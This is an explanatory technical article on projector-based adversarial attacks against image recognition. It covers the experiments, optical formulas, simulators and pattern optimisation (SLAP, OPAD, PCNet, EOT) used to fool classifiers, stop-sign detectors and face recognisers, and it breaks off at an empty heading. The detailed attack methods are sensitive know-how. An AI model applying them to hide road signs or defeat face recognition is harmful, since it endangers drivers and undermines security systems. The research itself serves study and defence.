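# Projector-based adversarial attacks on image recognition, compared with printed patches

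## What a projected attack is

A projector-based attack causes a camera-based recognition system to make mistakes by changing the light on an object without altering the object itself. A computer generates a pattern, a projector shines it on the target, and the system misidentifies the target or fails to detect it. Once the projector is off, the object looks as it did before. Researchers have published such attacks since 2018, first on toys and printed pictures, and later on household objects, road signs and human faces.

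### One pixel on a printed horse

In *Projecting Trouble*, Nichols and Jasper (2018) fixed a printed picture of a horse to an office wall and pointed a projector and a web camera at it. They fed the camera's images to an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. The classifier was a neural network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of very small pictures (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes, including horse, ship, frog and truck. Before the attack, the network gave "horse" a probability of 98%.

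The projected pattern was a black square, also 32 by 32 pixels, with a single coloured pixel in it. Five numbers describe such a pattern completely: two for the pixel's position and three for its amounts of red, green and blue. After crossing the room, the light from that pixel covered a visible patch of the scene, much more than one pixel in the camera's image. The pattern's background wasn't really black when projected, because a projector can only add light.

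Nichols and Jasper chose the five numbers using differential evolution, a search method related to genetic algorithms. It scores a population of candidate patterns, keeps the better ones and modifies them to produce the next round. They scored each candidate by projecting it onto the real picture, photographing the result and reading off the probability of "horse". The method suits this problem because it needs no formula for how that probability depends on the pattern, and nobody has an exact formula for a real projector, wall and lens. The search reduced the probability of "horse" to 22%.

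They then projected a pixel onto a toy car. Without the projection, the network had assigned a probability of 89% to automobile and 11% to truck. With it, the probabilities were 43% and 57%, so the label changed to truck.

Nichols and Jasper also ran a second round of tests, which is quoted less often but is more informative. They steadied the lighting and used ten figurines, one per class. They compared four conditions: ambient light (light not from the projector), plain white projector light, white projector light with one randomly placed pixel, and white projector light with a pixel chosen by the search. The results changed for six of the figurines. The table gives the mean probability that the network assigned to the correct class.

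| Figurine | Ambient light | Plain white light | Random pixel | Searched pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Cat | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Deer | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Dog | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Frog | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Truck | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Plain white light had nearly the same effect as the computed pattern. The comparison slightly understates what the search achieved, because its mean covers all 200 captures, including poor candidates, and an attacker would keep only the best one. But the best one was not much better. For the dog, the lowest probability was 0.123 in the 200 search captures and 0.136 in only 20 captures with a random pixel. The truck hardly counts as a success. Its probability never fell below 0.507 in any capture, and since the ten probabilities sum to one, the network still classified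 it as a truck every time.

The projections had no effect on the automobile, bird, horse or ship. Horse and automobile were the two classes with striking results in the first round. Changing the object (a figurine instead of a print, a red car instead of a yellow one) and the lighting was enough to make the effect disappear.

Nichols and Jasper acknowledged that this work was preliminary. Their set-up, which they call "a relatively easy first target", used a low-resolution network, ten classes that hardly resemble each other, and a projector, camera and object in fixed positions. In *SPAA*, Huang and Ling (2020) later tried the one-pixel method on harder targets, classifiers trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and larger pictures. No attempt to produce a chosen wrong label succeeded. Even after they enlarged the pixel to a square 41 pixels wide, each classifier gave a wrong label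 in only 8% to 23% of cases, or one to three of the thirteen test scenes. The 2018 experiment is therefore good evidence that added light can make a weak classifier mislabel an object, but poor evidence that a computed pattern does so better than a lamp would.

### The vocabulary of adversarial attacks

That last distinction is the one the field's central term rests on. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a recognition model gives a wrong output. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, state the usual problem as a search for the smallest sufficient change. If $x$ is the original image, $f$ the model and $\delta$ the change, the attacker solves

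$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta)\neq f(x).$$

The subscript $p$ selects a measure of size. $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ, $L_2$ is the Euclidean distance between the two images, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. The pattern on the printed horse had an $L_0$ size of one pixel, the smallest possible, but anyone in the room could have seen it. A tiny change in the projector's input can produce a large change in the camera's image, and stealthiness, meaning how little the projection alters the appearance of the scene, depends on the camera's image.

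The condition $f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)$ describes an untargeted attack, in which any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, the condition is $f(x+\delta)=t$, where $t$ is a specific wrong label chosen by the attacker. Targeted attacks are usually harder, as Huang and Ling's retest of the one-pixel method illustrates. A bright square in the picture could sometimes lower the probability of the right label, but it could rarely raise the probability of a specific wrong one, such as "mushroom". Studies report the attack success rate, which is the share of trials or video frames in which the model errs as intended. Each study defines its own trials, so percentages from different papers can't be compared without checking what each study counted.

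Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. With white-box access, they have its parameters and can calculate which small change to each input pixel would most reduce the score for the correct answer. With black-box access, they don't have the parameters. They can query the model repeatedly and observe its outputs, as in the search over the horse, which required hundreds of real projections. Or they can compute the pattern on a different model whose parameters they have and hope that it also works on the target. Guesmi and colleagues call this second method "grey-box", but this section follows other researchers in calling it black-box, because the attacker still lacks the target's parameters.

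What counts as an error depends on the kind of system. A classifier takes a picture and returns one label. An object detector takes a whole scene and returns a set of labelled boxes, so an attacker often only wants the box around the target to disappear. Robohub's *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* describes detectors as harder to fool because they process the entire image and can use context, such as an object's position in the scene. Driving systems may use both, with a detector finding the sign and a classifier then labelling the cropped image. A face recogniser compares a face with stored faces and returns a similarity score. A targeted attack on a face recogniser is impersonation, in which the system mistakes the attacker for a specific other person, and an untargeted attack is obfuscation, in which the system fails to recognise the attacker.

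### Light in place of print

All of these definitions allow the attacker to edit the image file directly. That is a strong assumption outside the laboratory, and much of the literature on physical attacks instead assumes that the attacker can only change what is in front of the camera. The standard method is the printed patch, an adversarial texture (the image computed to cause the error) that somebody prints and then attaches to the target, wears, or places beside the target. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known example, which used stickers on a stop sign. Other groups have printed posters that cover a whole sign and coloured spectacle frames for use against face recognisers.

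Huang and Ling write the camera's image as $I=\pi_c(l,s)$, where $s$ is the physical scene with its shapes and materials, $l$ is the light falling on it, and $\pi_c$ is everything the camera does. A printed patch changes $s$, while a projector adds to $l$ and leaves $s$ unchanged. The classifier receives only $I$, so in principle it doesn't matter which of the two the attacker changed.

*SLAP* (Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues, 2020) describes the advantages of projecting an attack instead of printing it. An attacker can turn a projection on for one passing car and off for the next, it leaves no trace, and it requires a line of sight to the target but no access to it. Changing the attack's goal takes a new image file rather than a new print. However, a projector can only add light. Nichols and Jasper had already pointed out that no projector can turn a dark surface white, and *SLAP* notes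 that a sticker on a stop sign can be black or white, while most projections onto the same sign look reddish. Bright surroundings also wash the pattern out. A projector has to stay in place, powered and aimed, for as long as the attack lasts, whereas a sticker keeps working after the attacker leaves. Whether the advantages outweigh these drawbacks has to be tested, and the answer may differ between a stop sign at noon and a face at an indoor checkpoint.

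### Where the boundary lies

In a projector-based attack, light travels from the projector to the target, then from the target's surface to the camera, so the target's colour and finish affect what the camera records. Several related attacks lack this path or add to it, but papers on the subject tend to group everything that involves light. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026), for example, lists projectors, laser beams and shadows together.

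- **Light sent into the lens.** Man, Li and Gerdes (2020), in *GhostImage*, also used a projector, but they aimed it at the camera, where reflections between the lens elements laid a pattern over the image of an object that the light had never touched.
- **Laser spots.** A laser puts a small, intense beam into the scene, and Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, set it apart from their own projector method because it cannot aim at a chosen label and its strength has practically no upper bound.
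- **Cast shadows.** These darken part of the target by blocking light, which is the one thing that a projector cannot do.
- **Projected images of whole objects.** *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020) describes a pedestrian projected onto a road, for which a Tesla on autopilot braked; the projection there *is* the false object, and no real object receives a wrong label.
- **Lamps worn on the body.** Infrared LEDs in a cap can light the wearer's face and upset a face recogniser, but somebody has to wear the cap, so the attack is not contactless.

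*Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to defeat face recognition, discusses an infrared laser together with projector attacks. The laser belongs in the first group because its beam goes to the camera's sensor, not the face.

The founding experiment does not fall clearly on either side of this boundary. Nichols and Jasper did not force their pixel to land on the target, and they found that a pixel on the background alone could change the prediction considerably. This is unsurprising for a classifier that takes in the whole picture, but it means that some of their effect may have come from light on the wall behind the object.

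### From 2018 to 2026

Researchers have since moved from asking whether light can cause errors at all to asking how faint, general and robust the pattern can be.

- **2018:** Nichols and Jasper presented their single pixel at a symposium in Arlington, Virginia, in October.
- **2019:** Worzyk, Kahlen and Kramer (2019), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks by Projecting Perturbations*, brought projected perturbations to a neural-network conference in Munich.
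- **2020:** *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2020) extended the idea to faces, Lovisotto and colleagues to stop signs, and Huang and Ling trained a neural network to imitate the project-and-capture process (everything that happens to the pattern between the projector's input and the camera's image) so that they could compute fainter patterns.
- **2021:** Gnanasambandam and colleagues wrote the optics down as an explicit model and derived from it which objects a projector can and cannot attack.
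- **2022:** Hu (2022), in *Adversarial Color Projection*, replaced detailed patterns with coloured light whose few physical parameters a black-box search adjusts.
- **By 2024:** a projector attack named AttrackZone, which *ControlLoc* (2024) discusses, had reached object trackers, the programs that follow one object through a video.
- **2025:** *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector* (2025) and Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProjAttacker*, returned to face recognition, while *CAPAA* (2025) used one pattern against several classifiers at once.
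- **2026:** Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026) projected infrared patterns onto targets, and Han, Deng and Huang (2026), in *VIPA*, computed a single pattern to work from many camera positions as well as on several classifiers.

Nearly all of these studies attack models built for one narrow task. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* notes that earlier light attacks mostly targeted convolutional networks, the dominant image-recognition design of the 2010s, rather than newer vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in words. Han and colleagues did include a more recent design, a vision transformer, among their three classifiers. The success rates in the older papers are at best a rough guide to how well these attacks would work on systems built on a large general-purpose model.

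## What happens to the light between projector and camera

An attacker with a projector controls only the projector's input, but the camera's image also depends on the lamp, the surface, other light in the room and the camera. An adversarial texture computed on a clean photograph usually consists of small colour differences from pixel to pixel. Projection and capture distort those differences, often so much that the model still gives the correct label.

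Gnanasambandam and colleagues describe four cases. With the projector off, the classifier labels the object correctly. Under uniform projector light it usually still does, although the figurine tests of 2018 showed that a weak network may not. If the projector shows the unmodified pattern from an ordinary digital attack, the label stays correct because the pattern reaches the camera weakened and discoloured. The label changes only in the fourth case, where the attacker has calculated beforehand how the projector and the surface will alter the pattern. Their method, OPAD, does this with an explicit formula.

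### The formula, term by term

For each point on the object, the formula is

$$g = V\,M(f) + b.$$

Here $f$ contains the red, green and blue values (each from 0 to 1) that the computer sends to the projector for that point, and $g$ contains the corresponding values that the camera records there. The previous section used $f$ for the classifier, which does not appear in this formula.

$M$ is the projector's nonlinear response to its input values. The emitted light follows a curve that typically rises slowly for dark inputs and steeply for bright ones, and $M$ applies this curve to each colour channel separately. The curve stays the same whatever the projector points at.

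$V$ is a 3-by-3 matrix that mixes the colours. Its first row gives how much of the projector's red, green and blue light reaches the camera's red channel, and the other two rows do the same for green and blue. The channels mix because the projector's colours aren't pure and the camera's colour filters overlap. $V$ also accounts for how the surface reflects each colour. Red paint, for example, reflects most of the red light that falls on it and absorbs most of the green and blue. A stop sign therefore needs one matrix for its red field and another for its white letters, and a patterned object may need a different one at every point.

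$b$ is an offset, the colour that the camera records from ambient light alone.

In the formula, each camera pixel depends on exactly one projector pixel. This is only approximately true in a real room, because lenses blur the pattern and light bounces from one part of an object to another. Gnanasambandam and colleagues allowed for blur outside the formula by computing one shared change for each block of pixels, up to 32 pixels wide. But the formula is easy to fit, since six photographs of a scene were enough to estimate all its terms.

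### An invented example with one channel

Suppose that there is only one colour channel, that the projector's curve is $M(f)=f^{2.2}$, and that at some point on the object $V=0.6$ and $b=0.1$. These numbers are made up for illustration. The camera then records

$$g = 0.6\,f^{2.2} + 0.1.$$

A digital attack has found that this point should have the value 0.4. If the attacker simply sends 0.4 to the projector, the camera records 0.18, less than half the intended value. This error is correctable. Solving the formula for $f$ gives

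$$f=\left(\frac{g-0.1}{0.6}\right)^{1/2.2},$$

so the attacker should have sent 0.73.

Now suppose the digital attack needs the value 0.05. The fraction becomes negative, so no projector input solves the equation. The camera records 0.1 when the input is 0, because the room isn't dark, and 0.7 when the input is 1. The attack can't make the camera record a value outside this range.

The curve also causes problems inside the range. Raising the input by 0.05 changes the camera's value by about 0.005 if the input starts at 0.1, by 0.03 if it starts at 0.5 and by 0.06 if it starts at 0.9. A small error in the input therefore causes a large error in the image at the bright end, while at the dark end a small error in reading the camera's value causes a large error in the estimated input. Gnanasambandam and colleagues encountered both problems with a real projector and kept their patterns to the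 middle of its range, which further reduced the set of available colours.

### The feasible set

With three channels, the possible inputs at one point fill a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. $M$ stretches or squeezes each side separately, turning the cube into a rectangular box. $V$ then slants and flattens the box, and $b$ shifts it away from black. The resulting solid is the feasible set, which contains every colour that the projector can make the camera record at that point.

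For computing an attack, it is more convenient to describe the set by changes from a starting image. Let $f_0$ be a uniform grey input and $g_0$ the image that the camera records under it. The achievable changes $\eta = g - g_0$ are then

$$\Omega=\{\,V M(f) - V M(f_0)\;:\;0\le f\le 1\,\}.$$

If an attack starts with the projector shining uniform grey, turning the projector down at one point darkens that point relative to its surroundings. The attack can therefore use dark spots as well as bright ones, although it can't make a spot darker than it would be under ambient light alone.

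If $M$ runs from 0 to 1, the volume of the feasible set is the absolute value of the determinant of $V$. Ignoring any mixing between channels, an invented white card that returns 0.6 of each colour has a feasible set of volume $0.6^3 = 0.216$. An invented red cloth that returns 0.6 of the red but only 0.05 of the green and the blue has one of volume 0.0015, less than a hundredth as large. The projector can make the cloth a brighter or darker red but can do very little else to it.

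Whether an attack can succeed depends on this set, on how visible a change the attacker will accept, and on the classifier. Gnanasambandam and colleagues work through the simplest case, a linear classifier, which multiplies the image by fixed weights $w$ and gives the correct label as long as $w\cdot g$ is positive. An attack then needs a change $\eta$ that lies in $\Omega$, is smaller than some limit $\alpha$, and satisfies

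$$w\cdot(g_0+\eta)<0.$$

If no such $\eta$ exists, no search method will find one. The OPAD paper concludes that its method can identify "exactly what objects can be attacked", which claims too much. The argument is exact for linear classifiers, but the networks in the paper's experiments are far from linear. For those networks, the feasible set shows which images are impossible, but not whether any possible image will fool the network.

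In a test on a cardigan, an unconstrained digital attack reached the label "vestment" using colours that the projector could not produce. When the attack was limited to colours the projector could produce, both the computed image and the camera's image of the real cardigan under the projection received the label "sweatshirt".

### Why brighter surroundings shrink the set

In the formula, ambient light appears only in $b$, and a larger $b$ moves the range upwards without shortening it. If the ambient light in the one-channel example were five times as strong, $b$ would be 0.5 and the range would run from 0.5 to 1.1. The camera would cut this range off at 1, the maximum pixel value. A camera with automatic exposure would also shorten the range, because it exposes each frame for less time in brighter surroundings, which reduces $V$ and $b$ together.

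Lovisotto and colleagues recorded that their camera chose an exposure of 33 milliseconds at 120 lux and 9 milliseconds at 600 lux. If the exposure in the invented example falls by the same ratio, and the sensor responds in proportion to light, then $V\approx0.16$ and $b\approx0.14$. The range is now 0.14 to 0.30, about a quarter of its former width.

The attacker can't recover the loss by changing the exposure, because that scales the brightest and darkest values the projector can produce by the same factor. The ratio between them is $(V+b)/b$, which falls from 7 to 2.2 in the example. Lovisotto and colleagues note that a 2,000-lumen projector puts about 2,000 lux on one square metre, while ambient light is around 500 lux in an office and 18,000 on a sunny day. On a white surface, the brightest projected point would then be five times as bright as the darkest in the office, but only 11% brighter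 in the sun.

### OPAD on real objects

Gnanasambandam and colleagues tested the method on a cardigan, a basketball, a mug and a teddy. For each object they computed 16 targeted white-box attacks, one for each combination of four wrong labels, two ImageNet classifiers (VGG-16 and ResNet-50) and two ways of limiting the size of the change. Of the 64 attacks, 31 (48%) produced the chosen label.

| Chosen wrong label | Cardigan | Basketball | Mug | Teddy |
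|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poncho | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wool | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Buckler (a small round shield) | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Whiskey jug | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

The choice of object strongly affected the success rate, while the classifier (17 successes of 32 for VGG-16, 14 of 32 for ResNet-50) and the way of limiting the change had little effect. Gnanasambandam and colleagues attribute the differences between objects to the optics, since the mug and the teddy have small feasible sets that no algorithm can enlarge.

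Optics can't be the whole explanation, though. The mug's feasible set is the same whichever label the attacker wants, but three of four attacks turned it into a whiskey jug and none turned it into a poncho. The teddy became wool three times and nothing else. On these two objects, six of the seven successes went to a label that resembles the object, which suggests that the classifier matters more than the surface. The teddy results also fit the optical account poorly because the same paper lists fabrics among the surfaces that are easy to attack, and a teddy is presumably covered in fabric. The experiment is consistent with the theory but tests it only weakly, since it used one object of each kind and there is no published comparison between the measured size of each feasible set and the success rate.

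A second experiment tests whether it helps to have a separate $V$ for each point. The target was a book, the classifier was VGG-16, and the wrong labels were fifteen randomly chosen ImageNet classes. OPAD succeeded for ten of them. The comparison method came from the 2020 study of projected light on faces, with its face-matching objective replaced by the classifier's. It applies a single colour correction to the entire scene, and it succeeded for three of the fifteen classes, all of which OPAD also achieved. The experiment used only one book and one network, but the two methods differ in little besides the colour model, so it is better evidence than the 64 attacks that the colour model contributes to OPAD's success.

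The corrected patterns were visible. For the book, the label "comic book" appeared only after Gnanasambandam and colleagues doubled the permitted change from 0.5 to 1.0, and "pretzel" only at 1.5. They state that OPAD can't be made unnoticeable because the pattern has to be strong enough both to survive the optics and to cross the classifier's decision boundary.

### Saturated and shiny surfaces

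A bright red shirt and an apple are two examples of difficult objects. The shirt's red channel is already close to the highest value the camera can record, so more red light barely changes it, and the cloth absorbs most of the added green and blue. In the formula, $V$ is nearly singular, so quite different projector inputs produce almost the same camera colour, and the feasible set is shaped roughly like a thin rod.

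An apple is a difficult target because its glossy surface reflects much of the light in one direction, as a mirror does. Where that direction leads to the camera, the image has a white highlight in which every channel is at its maximum. Elsewhere, much of the projector's light misses the camera, and the entries of $V$ are small.

The camera's sensitivity setting alone can saturate the image of a surface. Gnanasambandam and colleagues projected a pattern computed for ISO 800 onto a real metal stop sign. The classifier mislabeled the sign as "speed limit 60" at camera settings from ISO 200 to 1600, but at ISO 3200 many pixels reached their maximum value and the classifier labeled the sign correctly.

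The metal sign's vulnerability is consistent with the rule about shiny objects. Lovisotto and colleagues call traffic signs an easier target because of their high reflectivity, but the two papers use that word for different properties. A surface that returns a lot of light in many directions has large entries in $V$ and helps the attacker, while one that returns a lot of light in a single direction, like an apple's skin, usually doesn't.

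### Replacing the formula with a learned model

A computer can find a good pattern quickly only if it can calculate how each projector pixel affects the recognition model's output. Huang and Ling worked out that measuring these effects instead would take 196,608 real projections and photographs for a single step of improvement, with a projector input of 256 by 256 pixels in three colours. OPAD's formula makes those measurements unnecessary, as does any other differentiable model of the project-and-capture process.

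The light transport matrix is an older and more complete description than OPAD's. It lists how much every projector pixel contributes to every camera pixel, including through blur and bounced light. At the resolutions that Huang and Ling used, it would contain about 45 billion numbers, nearly all of which OPAD sets to zero. Later groups have looked for descriptions between these extremes, which they fit to photographs of the actual scene.

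| Model | Measurements for each scene | What represents the surface | Can it predict a new camera position? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPAD's formula | 6 photographs | A matrix and an offset at each point | No |
| Colour network of Lovisotto and colleagues | 27 projected colours | Its colour | Only for flat objects, with separate geometry |
| PCNet, from Huang and Ling | 500 projected images | A photograph under grey light | No |
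| Gaussian splatting, as in *VIPA* | Several patterns from each of 18 positions | Shape, colour and roughness | Yes |

### A small network for colours

Lovisotto and colleagues chose to predict the colour a camera records from measurements rather than from a physical model. That colour depends on the projector's strength and distance, the ambient light, the camera's exposure, and the colour and material of the surface, and an attacker may not know all of these. They projected a series of plain colours onto a stop sign and filmed the results. They then used these measurements to train a small neural network with two hidden layers to predict the recorded colour from the surface's own colour and the projected colour.

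During the filming, the camera took several frames to settle after each change of colour, so its image briefly depended on what the projector had shown before. Lovisotto and colleagues had to filter this lag out of their measurements, along with the sensor's noise. OPAD's formula leaves the lag out, as do the other models in this section.

The network can learn any smooth relation between the three colours, including the way a camera compresses bright tones, whereas OPAD's formula attributes all nonlinearity to the projector. On the stop sign, the network learned that projection could produce many bluish colours on the white parts but mostly shades of red on the rest. Research on printed patches uses a simpler check, a score for how far each colour is from those a printer can print. The list of printable colours is the same for every target, while the colours a projector can produce depend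 on the surface underneath.

The predictions had an average error below 1% per channel. They were most accurate in the brightest setting, 600 lux, where the attack was hardest to compute. For the detector YOLOv3, the loss that remained after optimisation (near zero when the detector no longer finds the sign) rose from 0.09 at 120 lux to 1.80 at 600 lux. Both trends probably occur because bright light reduces the range of colours the projector can produce, which makes the colours easier for the model to learn but gives the attack fewer to use.

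This approach is limited because it represents a surface only by its colour. Two red points receive the same prediction even if one of them is glossy or faces away from the projector. This matters little on a flat, evenly painted sign, and the model still worked after a change of camera, since Lovisotto and colleagues fitted it with a webcam and filmed the attacks with a phone. For curved objects, Lovisotto and colleagues say that an attacker would have to add a model of how the surface distorts the pattern. The network is also fitted to one level of ambient light.

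### PCNet: predicting the whole photograph

Huang and Ling trained a larger network, PCNet, to predict the camera's entire image from the projector's entire input. The first of its two parts, WarpingNet, learns the geometry and warps the projector's image so that every pixel sits where the camera would record it. The second, ShadingNet, learns the colours. It combines the warped image with a photograph of the scene under plain grey projector light, which shows what the surfaces look like. Grey works better than black because cameras produce noisy images in the dark.

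Because objects cast shadows, PCNet also receives a mask that marks where the projector's light arrives directly. Huang and Ling compared their method with a two-step alternative that first computes a digital attack on the photograph and then uses a second network to find the projector input that would produce the attacked image. When the target was a bucket, the digital attack placed part of its pattern in the bucket's shadow, where no projector light could reach. The second network could not find an input that reproduced the attacked image well, and produced a blurred pattern with dark blotches.

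Across thirteen scenes and ten wrong labels, the two-step method produced the chosen label in 20% to 41% of trials, depending on the classifier. The method built on PCNet did so in 68% to 92%, with changes of about the same overall size, although the two-step patterns scored slightly better on a measure of perceived colour difference. The two methods also search for patterns differently, so the simulator does not account for all of this gap. When any wrong label would do, the gap almost disappeared, and both methods fooled two of the three classifiers in every scene. Physical accuracy therefore seems to matter most when an attacker needs a specific wrong label.

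PCNet learns from examples, and it makes mistakes. On coloured test images, its prediction differed from the real photograph by 10.5 on the $L_2$ measure, against 12.0 for a version without the mask and the rough shading image computed from it. The changes made by the attacks measured roughly 6 to 12, so PCNet's error was about as large as the effect it had to predict. The error is probably smaller for attack patterns, which are faint and much less colourful than the test images. To compensate for the error, Huang and Ling optimised for patterns that fool the classifier by a wide margin in simulation.

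A more basic limit is that PCNet works for only one arrangement of projector, camera, object and room light. WarpingNet learns where each projector pixel lands in one photograph. If the camera moves, the pixels land elsewhere, shadows appear in new places and highlights move across the surface. PCNet cannot predict these changes because it has no representation of the object. Huang and Ling also list sensitivity to room light among its limitations. *CAPAA* uses the same simulator, retrained for its scenes, so it has the same limits.

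### Gaussian splatting: separating shape, material and light

To predict the image from a new position, a simulator needs a model of the scene's surfaces and materials. *GS-ProCams* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds such a simulator by adapting Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged blobs. In this version, each blob is flat and has a position, orientation, size and opacity, and two material properties: albedo (the share of each colour it reflects) and roughness.

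The simulator follows the light in order. It finds the point on the surface that a given camera pixel shows, and then the projector pixel that lights this point. The light arriving from the projector is

$$L_p=\kappa*\left(G_p\,f^{\gamma_p}\right),$$

where $\gamma_p$ describes the projector's curve, $G_p$ its power, and $\kappa$ is a small blur that mixes each pixel with its neighbours. The camera then records

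$$g=\mathrm{clamp}\left[\left(\rho\,L_p\cos\theta+a\right)^{1/\gamma_c},\,0,\,1\right].$$

*VIPA* writes out this second step in full. Here $\rho$ is the fraction of light that the material sends towards the camera, $\theta$ is the angle at which the light strikes the surface, $a$ is the remaining light in the scene, and $\gamma_c$ is the camera's own curve. The clamp cuts off values that the sensor can't record.

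These are OPAD's three terms in a different form. The curve $\gamma_p$ corresponds to $M$, the product of $\rho$ and $\cos\theta$ to $V$, and $a$ to $b$. OPAD measures $V$ and $b$ from one camera position. The simulator derives their counterparts from the shape and the material, so it can recalculate them for other camera positions and predict how a highlight moves as the camera moves.

Ambient light is hard to account for when the camera position can change. With a fixed camera, an attacker can photograph the scene while the projector shows black, then add the projector's contribution to that photograph. No such photograph exists for a new camera position. An earlier simulator that also predicted new viewpoints avoided the problem by requiring a dark room and an extra lamp at the camera. Deng and colleagues instead give every patch a leftover colour that varies with the viewing direction.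 They report that their simulator works under ordinary room light, needs a tenth of the graphics memory for training and runs 900 times faster.

This model's approximations will make it fail in some cases. The leftover colour depends on the viewing direction but not on the pattern, so the simulator can't predict how a bright spot on one part of an object will light up another part. The blur is the same everywhere in the image, although a real projector is sharper in some places than in others. The simulated light also doesn't weaken with distance. The model describes materials by albedo and roughness, so it can't represent light that enters a surface and comes out somewhere else, as it does in skin.

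*VIPA* reports more practical failures. Its method reconstructs the object from photographs taken at 18 positions under several patterns, and adding many more positions can make the matching between photographs fail. The method failed on a potted plant because the leaves hide one another. It also failed on a basketball with dark brown and black areas, which reflected too little light for the simulator to recover their material or outline. OPAD had succeeded on half of its attempts with a different basketball, but it did not have to reconstruct the ball in three dimensions. *VIPA*'s richer model needs more light back from the object to work at all. The object must also stay still from the first photograph to the final projection. In the experiments, even a slight accidental movement could spoil the alignment and force a restart.

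## How the pattern is computed and kept faint

A simulator of the project-and-capture process predicts what the camera will record for any projector image, but the attacker still has to choose the image. Huang and Ling state this as a problem with two conditions. If $x$ is the projector's input, $I(x)$ the camera's picture of the scene under it, and $c$ the attacked classifier, the attacker looks for an $x$ such that

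$$c\big(I(x)\big)=t\quad\text{and}\quad D\big(I(x),\,I(x_0)\big)<\varepsilon.$$

Here $t$ is the chosen wrong label, $D$ measures the difference between two pictures, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference the attacker will accept. The comparison picture $I(x_0)$ shows the "normal" scene, which is already lit by a plain projector image (mid-grey in Huang and Ling's experiments).

A stronger pattern fools the classifier more reliably but is also easier to see. In OPAD, the method built on an explicit optical formula, Gnanasambandam and colleagues set a limit on the change in advance. They take one step of an ordinary digital attack on the camera's picture and work out which projector input would produce the altered picture. They then clip values to the projector's range, convert the result back into a camera picture, and repeat the cycle 20 times. The limit is hard to choose, because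 the attack fails if it is too low and the pattern is more visible than necessary if it is too high.

### SLAP: three terms in one sum

SLAP, the stop-sign attack by Lovisotto and colleagues, has no fixed limit. It combines everything undesirable about a pattern into one number, called the loss, and adjusts the pattern to make that number smaller:

$$J\big(P(w)\big)+\lambda\,\|P(w)-s\|_p+\mathrm{TV}(w).$$

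Here $w$ is the pattern, $s$ is a picture of the sign without the projection, and $P(w)$ is the sign's predicted appearance under the pattern.

$J$ is the detection score. For an object detector, it is the sum of the probabilities that each candidate box contains a stop sign. The sum includes every box because the attack fails if any box keeps a high score. For a classifier that labels cropped pictures of signs, $J$ is the probability of "stop sign".

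The middle term measures the size of the change, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. A larger $\lambda$ gives a fainter pattern that is less likely to work. Because $s$ shows the sign without any projection, the change includes the projector's own light, whereas Huang and Ling's comparison picture keeps that light out of the change.

$\mathrm{TV}$, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth patterns. Cameras blur fine detail, so a pattern that depended on it would not work once captured. A smooth pattern can still be conspicuous, since a uniform bright red has a total variation of zero. Lovisotto and colleagues also restrict the pattern to a grid of 25 by 25 single-colour cells so that it still works when the sign looks small.

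Every part of this sum is differentiable, so the computer can change all the cells at once in the direction that lowers the loss. Lovisotto and colleagues keep each value within the projector's range by passing it through a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1, so they don't need OPAD's cutting-off step.

### Averaging over distance, angle and brightness

A pattern computed for one picture of the sign often fails once the sign appears larger, smaller or at an angle. Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with this by minimising the average score over many simulated pictures. In SLAP, the detection score becomes

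$$\mathbb{E}_{b\sim B,\;m\sim M}\Big[J\big(b+m\cdot P(w)\big)\Big],$$

where $b$ is a randomly chosen picture of a road, $m$ is a random set of changes to the sign's appearance, and the plus sign stands for placing the altered sign in the road picture. The computer makes a batch of 20 such pictures, runs the detector on all of them, adjusts the pattern to lower the combined score and then makes a new batch. A full run uses about 30,000 synthetic pictures and no further projections. It varies five conditions.

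| Condition | Simulated range |
|---|---|
| Distance | Sign size from 25 to 90 pixels |
| Viewing angle | Up to 30° either way, horizontally and vertically |
| Rotation of the sign | Up to 5° either way |
| Brightness | Up to 13 steps either way on a scale of 0 to 255 |
| Proportions of the picture | 4:3 to 16:9 |

The minimum size is the smallest at which the detector still finds an unaltered sign with high confidence, since an attacker gains nothing by hiding a sign the detector would miss anyway. The proportions vary because detectors often squeeze the camera's frame into a square, which distorts the sign.

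Averaging can favor a pattern that fails at some distances, as an invented example shows. Suppose the detector reports a stop sign when the score is above 0.4, the threshold Lovisotto and colleagues used for YOLOv3. Pattern A lowers the score to 0.05 from nearby but leaves it at 0.90 from far away, an average of 0.475. Pattern B lowers it to 0.30 at both distances, which hides the sign at both, and EOT selects B over A. But if a pattern C had scores of 0.05 and 0.50, its average would be 0.275, and EOT would select C over B even though the detector would find the sign from far away. Lovisotto and colleagues partly compensate by applying the update twice for the worst-performing fifth of the batches.

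EOT also optimizes a pattern only for conditions within the simulated ranges. Thirteen brightness steps are about 5% of the scale, far less than the difference between a dim hall and a sunlit street. Lovisotto and colleagues computed new patterns for each of the five ambient light levels they tested.

### SPAA's alternating procedure

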